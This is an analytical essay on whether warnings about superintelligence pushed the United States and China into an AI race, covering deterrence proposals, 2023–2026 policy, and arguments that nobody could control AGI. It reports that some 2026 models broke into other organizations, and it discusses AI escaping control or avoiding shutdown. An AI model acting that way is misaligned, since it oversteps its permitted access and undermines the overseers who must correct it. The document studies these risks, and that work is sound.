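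To see how much less likely, suppose the rival races with probability *q* if we race and *r* if we hold back. Racing is then worth 3 − 2*q* on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3*r*, so holding back is better only if *r* is less than two thirds of *q*. If China were 90% likely to race when America does, American restraint would have to bring that below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think restraint would have a large effect, because racing convinces a rival that it must race too. They would also use inspections and penalties such as sanctions to make racing less attractive.

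The scores may also rate racing too highly. If human extinction is much worse than domination by a rival, a race between two countries could be worse for each than letting the other win. In that case, a government should hold back even if it is certain that its rival will race.

### Deterrence instead of a race

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that the stakes are this high but rejects a race. Schmidt wrote it with Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. They fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival, much as some people during the Cold War said they would rather be dead than Red.

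*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that each power should threaten to stop any rival that tries to build superintelligence. The response would begin with secret sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and include bombing data centers only as a last resort. If every government expected this response, none would try to build superintelligence. The paper calls the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutually assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because it expects retaliation.

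Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could gain time but doubt it would last. Better chips and algorithms may eventually let a country build superintelligence without a large data center that anyone could find and attack. If AI projects become very good at resisting sabotage, only the threat of missiles will be left. A government might then bomb a building where it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model. Rendall and his colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, though either might take the risk if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

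The threat also works only if both governments already believe that superintelligence would be decisive or disastrous. Chinese leaders who thought of AI as an ordinary industry would not expect an attack on a data center, and would probably see one as unprovoked aggression. The United States could try to convince them beforehand that superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world. But if China is not yet racing, that might persuade it to start.

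## Did governments answer the warnings with safety measures or with a race?

At a summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Fifteen months later, at another summit, the American vice president warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. People who had warned about AI clearly helped bring about the declaration, but it is much harder to show that they contributed to the vice president's position.

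### The attention of 2023

The pause letter of March 2023 asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not voluntarily stop training their largest models. No lab stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium. But in April, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law responded to the letter. Though they found parts of it alarmist, they agreed that powerful AI needed political attention and asked for a world summit.

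On 16 May Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong", and proposed an agency to license the most capable models. On 24 May, in London, he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned law, but he took this back within days. Abiri cites the threat in describing how companies and governments use competition to argue against rules.

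On the day he made that threat, Altman joined Hassabis and Amodei in a meeting with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Sunak's office said they had discussed risks up to "existential threats". All three visitors signed the one-sentence statement on extinction six days later. In June Sunak announced an AI safety summit, which he held at Bletchley Park in November. The sequence suggests that the warnings influenced him, although he also wanted a field in which Britain could lead.

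The main safety measures of those two years were these:

- July 2023: Seven companies promised the White House that they would have their models tested, partly by outsiders, before release.
- October 2023: President Biden ordered developers to tell the government when they trained very large models, and to share the results of their safety tests.
- November 2023: Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes to test frontier models.
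- May 2024: Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act came into force, with extra duties for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

ChatGPT would have forced governments to respond even if nobody had mentioned extinction. That response might have looked like Italy's, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month from the end of March 2023 because of concerns about privacy and children. Governments that had listened to the warnings worried about other risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control. So governments probably acted when they did because of ChatGPT, though the warnings shaped much of what they chose to act on.

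None of these measures limited how fast a lab could train a better model. Only the Seoul promise involved stopping at all, and in 2026 Anthropic, which had signed it, weakened its own pledge to pause. The Biden administration tightened restrictions on chip sales to China two weeks before it issued the safety order, so it was already trying both to make AI safer and to stay ahead of China.

### The turn of 2025

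Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that reasoned about as well as OpenAI's best. Investors panicked a week later, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its value in a day. R1 can't have prompted the repeal, which the Republican platform had promised in July 2024, but it may explain some of the urgency that followed, since Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

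At the Paris summit that February, Vice President JD Vance warned about both regulation and authoritarian governments using AI for spying and propaganda. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Trump administration renamed the American institute in June and has since renamed it again. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) gives its current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

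The new names exaggerate the change in Britain, where the institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities. The American government made a bigger shift in its July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*. It promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", a phrase that Rendall and colleagues quote as an example of a dangerous approach. But it also called for research on controlling AI and told the renamed American center to test frontier models for national security risks.

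In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Abiri reports that the ban's supporters said America would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

### Did officials hurry because of the warnings?

If the warnings caused this turn, we would expect some officials to have cited the danger of AI as a reason to go faster. *Winning the Race* doesn't cite it. It argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits, an argument people have made about many industries. Republicans had complained in their platform that Biden's order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Neither argument depends on superintelligence.

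Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, saw the danger of AI as a reason for America to lead, but he also wanted the government and the companies to work together on safety. Days before leaving office, he told Axios that the next few years would decide both whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed.

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, one of the most detailed warnings in print, which forecasts a race between America and China that may end with AI killing everyone. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then end up enslaved to Chinese AI. The part of the forecast about China evidently weighed on him at least as much as the part about extinction. The forecast probably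 did not give him his fear of China, since he had been worried about China for years, but it also did not give him a strong enough reason to stop.

Abiri has a different explanation for the turn. He calls the dominant view the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month of extra speed does more for national security than any safety rule could. He thinks it survives because companies prefer to avoid oversight and politicians prefer simple stories. It rests on three assumptions:

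1. Dropping the rules produces a lead that lasts.
2. The rules slow companies down a lot.
3. Being ahead makes the country safer than the rules would.

Abiri rejects all three. He makes a good case against the first, because rivals catch up within months, and against the third, because unregulated models can help anyone attack computer systems or make biological weapons. He is less convincing about the second. He argues that well-designed rules often help innovation, and says that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", which ignores the large part played by subsidies and engineering. A duty to publish a safety plan may burden a lab very little. But a law that made labs wait two or three months before using a new model to build the next one, as Amodei has proposed, could only do good by slowing them down.

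Abiri argues that companies and politicians would talk about a race with China whether or not anyone had warned about superintelligence. Technology companies' lobbying supports his argument. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, as saying that these companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI, which had tried to weaken or defeat bills that would have required outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

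The change of administration therefore explains the 2025 shift in policy better than the warnings do, though lobbying and DeepSeek probably reinforced the shift. Some people have both promoted the race and warned about the risk. Dean Ball, who helped draft *Winning the Race* at the White House and now works for OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act".

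### The test of autumn 2026

By then the "Pacing the Frontier" letter was out, and the companies themselves were arguing for slowing down. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Six days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking for outside evaluators in the labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Altman and Musk said they agreed.

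The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already rejected a pause on 8 September. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause," and if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". No other serving American official has come so close to publicly describing a decisive strategic advantage. He was responding to warnings, but they didn't make him want to go faster. In November he also said that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own AI chips. If that is true, a short pause would be less risky for America than his first remark suggests.

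Trump dismissed the danger. According to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026), he said on 14 September that all the country needed was a smart president. He phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and said that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He suggested that China might be behind some of the criticism of AI. He has also written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report.

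Trump thinks the claim that AI could escape control is a hoax, so fear of that danger isn't why he is racing. He accepts only the message that AI brings a strategic advantage. He may have picked this up indirectly from people who had read Bostrom, but the idea is obvious enough that he hardly needed a philosopher to suggest it. His preference for the word "superintelligence" is also weak evidence that Bostrom's readers influenced him. Lautier reports in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that Trump uses the word because he thinks there is nothing artificial about the technology. When his officials talk about superintelligence, they often just mean AI.

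On 3 November the Republicans lost both houses of Congress, and five days later CBS broadcast an interview by Douthat in which Trump sounded more flexible. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, as long as they did not put America in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He said he would work with Democrats on AI safety. But he also made the argument for joining the race, without the fear of AI that usually goes with it: "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," as Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports.

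Trump's claim that China has no guardrails is false. In *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times (环球时报), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University says China has a fairly complete system of AI regulation, including special rules for human-like AI and for agents. She has reason to present China favorably, and rules about chatbots that imitate people would do little to stop a superintelligence. But an American official who believes China has no AI rules will overestimate what America loses by having its own.

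### What came of the accord

On 29 September Trump issued an executive order on AI and signed an accord with six companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance presented it as a way to work with companies instead of regulating them. The accord is voluntary and, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

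Officials met the signatories again on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed to do the following:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
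| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Two months after the signing, the accord had produced a schedule. The controls address the kind of incident OpenAI and Anthropic had that summer, when their models broke into other organizations. This suggests that the incidents influenced the accord more than the older arguments about extinction did. Although the lab chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor might still find problems the lab would rather not see. The schedule doesn't slow training, so the companies can meet every deadline and race as hard as before.

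### What came of the talks with China

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in late September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. They also agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the talks should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

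Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that the two agreed humans should take part in any major military decision that involves AI. This goes beyond a statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi expressed a broader wish to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

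Either side gives up very little by promising to keep humans involved, because no general wants to hand a war over to a machine that might lose it. The promise is also hard to check. But a government that had adopted the warnings only as a reason to hurry would not need an incident channel or shared testing methods. Worried researchers have recommended such measures for years, and these might help if an AI escaped control.

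The competition continued through the same week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Spying allegations involving Nvidia had just increased the pressure for such limits, so the new limits are weak evidence about the effect of the warnings. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that on the day Trump met Xi, he told the leaders of the Pacific economies that America would oppose "any form of globalist regulation". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the chip disputes remained unresolved. The two leaders planned to meet again in Miami in December.

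### Which governments passed laws?

The European Union went furthest with safety measures. Since August 2026 its Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, before ChatGPT and the pause letter, and legislators added the rules for these models later. The final text mentions models that copy themselves and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", so the warnings plainly influenced that part. The EU also says it wants to become a global leader in AI, and it has postponed its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. It has therefore both regulated and competed, but it competes for commercial reasons and has shown no sign of trying to reach superintelligence first.

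California passed its law in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. Large developers must publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and report serious incidents. The law counts a model escaping its developer's control as a catastrophic risk. New York followed in December 2025, and Illinois passed a law later. All three states regulated without having a foreign policy to consider. Most leading American labs are based in California, and they kept releasing more powerful models after the law took effect. This is some evidence for Abiri's claim that a country can regulate without losing its lead, but it also shows that these rules barely slow developers down.

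Under Trump, the US federal government has mainly raced, and most of its safety measures are voluntary for companies. Lautier reports that a December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and Trump's AI adviser to prepare a single federal law to replace them. Britain has one of the world's best government AI testing teams but has repeatedly put off a law on frontier models. China has regulated AI products heavily while funding an effort to catch up, which its government began before it said much about catastrophe.

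The new Congress could change the American position in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Candidates also campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so we can't treat that as a vote about extinction. Voters also approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centers. If enough places restrict them, complaints about power and water could slow AI more than the accord does.

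Legislators from both parties have supported bills that would require frontier developers to follow a risk management framework. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" in May 2025, now hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. But Trump can veto any bill, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. If every member voted, the Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

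## How can people warn about AI without making it more attractive?

Trump believes AI will make its owner powerful but calls the idea that it could escape control a hoax. People who warn about AI therefore have to consider which part of a warning their listeners will believe. They can keep quiet, or warn a few powerful people in private. If they warn the public, they can stress that whoever builds AGI first will gain great power, or that nobody who builds superintelligence will be able to control it.

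### Silence and private warnings

People who worry that a warning would inspire someone to build AGI can choose not to give it. Some people have kept quiet about techniques for much the same reason. In 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its research by default because it feared the results would help people build more powerful AI. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gives another example in his LessWrong essay *What just happened?* (2026). As he understands it, a pseudonymous researcher called Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers) more than a year before it became mainstream, but did not publicize it widely.

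A technique that few people know is easier to hold back than the idea of superintelligence, which had been in print since 1965. Silence about the danger would also have given researchers and governments less reason to prepare. People who keep quiet also get no credit for it. A member of ACS, a research group, replied to Ngo that in early 2023 the group had discussed several easy ways to make language models more capable. It published none of them, and it had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

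Silencing people can backfire. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it. The idea became famous as Roko's basilisk and probably reached far more readers than if he had left it alone.

Someone who warns in private can choose responsible listeners and answer their questions. Open Philanthropy hoped for this kind of influence when it took a seat on OpenAI's board. But people powerful enough to slow AI down can often build it too. Altman and Musk discussed the danger in private before founding OpenAI.

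Outsiders also can't tell when someone has objected in private. Ngo understands that Paul Christiano, while working at OpenAI, opposed the plan to build larger language models for the sake of alignment research. Ngo can't find any public criticism of the company from Christiano's time there. Because Christiano was widely respected, other researchers took his presence as a reason to trust OpenAI's strategy. Christiano might have lost his influence inside the company if he had spoken out, and Ngo admits that he did no better himself when he worked there.

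### Telling officials about the advantage

Aschenbrenner and some other writers have publicly stressed the strategic advantage of AI. Officials who ignore warnings about extinction may respond to national security arguments by protecting the labs from spies and funding safety research. But this message also raises enmity, because it makes a rival's victory look worse. A listener can also accept the claims about strategic advantage and ignore the rest, as Trump did.

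Leaving the advantage out could be misleading, though. A government that could control a superintelligence would become extremely powerful, and officials would be right to want to know that. So the choice between the two public messages depends partly on whether anyone could control one.

### Why a race might have no winner

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) makes the fullest argument that nobody could control AGI. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter. He thinks companies and countries are racing because each believes intelligence is power and that it would use that power best. In his view, they assume that AGI, like earlier technologies, will obey whoever builds it.

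Aguirre first addresses obedience, arguing that developers can train a model to say the right things but have no method, even in theory, for making it care about people. He compares such a model to a psychopath who knows what others consider right and can act accordingly when it suits him. A capable system with almost any goal would also have reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down, since both would help it reach the goal.

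Even a loyal superintelligence would be too fast and complicated for people to direct. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose employees all work at a hundred times her speed. She could still give orders, but she could not follow what the company was doing. He thinks the gap between a person and a superintelligence would be wider, more like the gap between a fern and General Motors. The fern could not control the company even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wants.

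Even if the winner kept control of its superintelligence, it would have to stop everyone else from building one, and its rivals would expect this. The AI would threaten every other country whether or not its owner controlled it, and without control it would threaten the owner's country too. Nuclear-armed governments would therefore have a reason to steal or destroy it before it was finished. Aguirre concludes that unless the racers agree to stop, the race will end in a catastrophic war or in victory for the AI itself.

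He developed the first part of this argument later in 2025 in *Control Inversion*. He says there that people meaningfully control an AI only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. In this essay the chief executive lives at a fiftieth of her company's speed, so a year of its business takes about a week of her life. Competition weakens control further, because companies that stop to check their AI's decisions fall behind those that don't. Aguirre concludes that the first group to build a superintelligence would control it only briefly, if at all, so winning the race would only determine who released it.

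Aguirre's claim is more modest than the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. Aguirre accepts that a world full of uncontrolled AI might even turn out well for people. His argument against racing requires only that the builder lose power, which should matter to an ambitious government whether or not it expects extinction. He points out that if humanity loses control to AI, the Chinese Communist Party and the American government lose control of their countries too.

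But Aguirre has not shown that control is impossible. He says its impossibility "approaches a mathematical fact", and cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he paraphrases as saying that a control system needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has degrees of freedom. People might not need to follow everything a superintelligence did, just as a driver can steer a car without controlling every piston, although a superintelligence might try to outwit them and a car does not. Aguirre concedes that the formal results are less thorough than proofs in pure mathematics, and that very carefully built AI with mathematically verified safety might be controllable in theory.

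### From research to campaigning

MIRI had once hoped to build a safe superintelligence itself. In January 2024, it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time. It now wanted the major powers to halt frontier AI development worldwide. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became the main product of this campaign.

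In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, were among those who signed it. Signers had to agree only that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, not that control is impossible. That made the statement easier to sign, but a government could read the same text as a list of problems to solve before its rivals do.

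### How could listeners respond?

Someone who hears a warning may decide that controlling AI is an engineering problem and hurry to solve it. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence to do this, and Anthropic and OpenAI have hoped to use AI to help align later AI systems. Aguirre replies with another story about the fern. The fern charms a first grader, who writes instructions for a second grader, who writes some for a third, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each step seems to work, but the company ends up serving the fern only as much as its leaders happen to care about ferns.

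He also distinguishes control from alignment. A superintelligence with excellent values might still refuse its builder's orders, so a government that solved alignment would not necessarily gain any power. This should discourage anyone who wants to dominate a rival, but it is less likely to discourage an idealistic founder, who may be happy to hand the future to a benevolent machine. Warning that superintelligence can't be controlled may therefore work better on governments than on the kind of people who founded the first labs.

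Other listeners won't believe the warning. In 2023 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that AI is easier to control than people are, because its developers can examine and change every number inside it. A commenter in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* replied that we could have no direct insight into a mind more intelligent than ours, and that its values might drift without our noticing. Examples may persuade doubters better than arguments do. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 after their models broke into other organizations, though both had known the theoretical arguments for years. But a government could see a break-in as a security fault that better engineers would have prevented.

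The hardest person to answer is one who accepts the warning but expects a rival to ignore it. Aguirre replies that countries can recognize that they are in a "suicide race". He thinks this happened late in the Cold War, when both sides learned that smoke from burning cities could cause a nuclear winter, so even an unanswered attack would be disastrous for the attacker. Significant arms reductions followed. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because both sides kept thousands of warheads to deter each other. A superintelligence that nobody can control would be useless as a deterrent, so it should be easier to give up than nuclear weapons.

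A simple calculation shows when fear of a rival should outweigh fear of losing control. Suppose a government values a superintelligence under its own control at 100, one under its rival's control at −100, and one that nobody controls at −1,000. The government is certain that its rival will build one. If it races too, it has an even chance of winning, but the extra hurry makes loss of control 2 percentage points more likely. Let *c* be the chance that a builder would keep control without the extra hurry. The chance of winning adds 100*c* to the expected value of racing, and the added risk of losing control subtracts 20, so the government should race only if *c* is above 20%.

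| Chance that the builder keeps control | Gain from racing | Cost of the extra hurry | Net value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 20 | +70 |
| 50% | 50 | 20 | +30 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 | −10 |

A government convinced that controlling AI is nearly impossible should hold back even though its rival won't. But a warning could cut its confidence in control from 90% to 50% without changing what it does. If racing raised the risk of an accident by 10 percentage points instead of 2, the government should hold back unless it was certain of keeping control. So showing officials that racing makes an accident more likely may help as much as convincing them that control is nearly impossible.

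Holding back would not protect a country if its rival built an uncontrollable AI. Aguirre therefore wants the United States and China each to decide, for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence, and then to sign an agreement that limits how much computing anyone can use to train or run an AI and lets each country check on the other. He thinks inspectors could enforce the limit because only a few companies make the necessary chips. In exchange, he offers governments powerful AI tools that would advance medicine and science without combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy.

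Some people take the argument seriously and keep building AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that *Control Inversion* "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety".

### What message tests have found

The most relevant experiment was part of a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes. GovAI is a research center that studies how to govern AI. It told everyone that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random:

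- An official argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Hawking gave a similar warning and said that AI should be used for the good of all people.

Musk's article reduced agreement that America should invest more in military AI by 27%. The other two articles had little effect. Since Hawking's article warned of the same war, the difference may have come from the wording, the speaker or chance. Even participants who read no article had heard about an arms race, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of talking about a race. It also tested fear of war rather than fear of losing control of AI.

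A much smaller experiment, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, asked 42 people from a LessWrong chat group how likely the United States and China were to cooperate in four ways. About half first imagined being an American president who learns of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. Imagining the crisis seemed to make people expect more cooperation. The sample was small and nearly everyone in it was presumably familiar with AI risk, so this is weak evidence about anyone else.

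Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the greatest potential to get people to act. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 pause letter and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025 after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

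Trippenbach and colleagues think people already in AI safety are unusual in being able to act on a message about death. If so, public warnings about extinction may have prompted a small group that included future founders to act, but not the voters who could have made governments restrain those founders.

A poll by another advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute, seems to point the other way. In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, the highest-rated reasons for not developing advanced AI all involved human extinction, humans becoming enfeebled or the concentration of power. The two findings are compatible, because someone can agree that extinction is the best reason to stop AI and still do nothing. A March 2025 YouGov poll that the institute cites found that 74% of adults worried about AI concentrating power in technology companies, twice as many as worried that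 it would end the human race. This may favor Aguirre's message over Yudkowsky's, since Aguirre argues mainly about who would hold power.

Demanding a ban has a drawback too. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll that paired each policy with the strongest objection to it, voters preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation. The poll had a margin of error of 4.2 points, and support for oversight held up when the questions were worded differently. But all these groups want AI regulated, and GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* notes that survey results depend heavily on how the questions are framed.

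None of these studies isolates the effect of a warning on officials, investors or people who might found a lab. We can't infer much from ordinary adults' support for regulation about whether the same message would lead an ambitious engineer to start a company. It would be very hard to measure this directly in an experiment. Researchers would need about 2,300 suitable people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share who found a lab, and there may not be that many suitable people in the world.

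### Movements that bring about what they oppose

Ngo calls the tendency of some people to produce the opposite of their stated goals "pessimization". His essay is mostly about alignment researchers. In 2021 John Schulman was working at OpenAI on WebGPT, a program that let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers him arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up, and several researchers who worried about alignment joined the project. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

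Something similar happened at DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, helped start DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher, in 2020. He then led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback. DeepMind presented Sparrow as alignment research, but it was also important for Gemini.

Christiano has argued that human feedback mattered little to ChatGPT's success. Ngo counters with OpenAI's finding that people preferred answers from a model trained with human feedback to answers from a model with more than a hundred times as many parameters. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, told Ngo that this result probably exaggerates the benefit, because the smaller model had been trained to please the same group of people who judged it.

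Ngo blames both individuals and the AI safety community. People can nearly always imagine some future in which their work makes AI safer. For example, those who wanted to speed up one part of AI development often assumed that another part would limit progress later, but others in AI safety were finding reasons to speed up that other part too. The rest of the community seldom objected, because its members were afraid to criticize powerful people and thought it polite to take their stated motives at face value.

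He isn't certain that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he concludes that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their goals shouldn't be trusted with great power. Another, less damning explanation is that making AI more capable was probably easier than making it safe, so researchers who sincerely tried to do both would have ended up mostly making it more capable. Even so, they could have noticed this sooner.

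Ngo proposes three norms:

1. Choose as if you were deciding for many people in your position, not just for yourself. Someone who wants to race because his side is good should ask what would happen if everyone who believed that did the same.
2. State publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, and admit it when they turn out to be false. Ngo says that if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention for Anthropic not to advance AI's capabilities, people could have responded much more easily when he started pushing the frontier.
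3. Be willing to give up money, prestige or power. He considers criticizing powerful people better evidence of integrity than giving to charity.

These norms could also help people who give warnings. A campaigner could say in advance what would show that a message was backfiring, such as officials quoting it to support a faster national program, and change the message if that happened.

The ACS researcher thinks the norms are hard to live by. Ngo admires Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and then warned the public about it. But people listened to Kokotajlo largely because he had worked there. If he had been cautious enough never to join, far fewer people would have listened. Ngo replied that he was mainly trying to influence a few leaders, whose example would make it easier for others to improve.

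### Have the warners been too timid?

Ngo thinks the alignment community was too timid. He praises Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in TIME, which called for an international halt to large training runs, as one of the few clear examples of courage. He also found that he had once downvoted a post about the community's reluctance to criticize AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. Nate Soares also called for courage in June 2025, arguing that listeners notice when a speaker seems embarrassed by his own warning, and that officials were more receptive to a plain statement of the danger than many campaigners expected.

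Timid warnings may also attract more builders, since people have more reason to join the race if they think losing control is only a possibility. If campaigners play down the danger to sound reasonable but still describe AI as just as powerful, their warnings could be the kind most likely to recruit competitors.

Campaigning on jobs and children avoids advertising AI's power, and it may bring in more voters. But the resulting laws may deal mainly with those issues. Rules that protect teenagers from chatbots would do little to stop a lab from training a superintelligence that it never sells to the public. A campaigner who cares mostly about extinction but never mentions it is also hiding his real reason, and he could lose people's trust when they find out.

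Courage doesn't justify claiming more than you believe. Many people who worry about AI put the chance of extinction closer to 10% than 100%, so they can't honestly tell a government that everyone will die. But they can say that no company has shown how it would control a superintelligence. They can also demand that nobody build one until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, as the October 2025 statement does.
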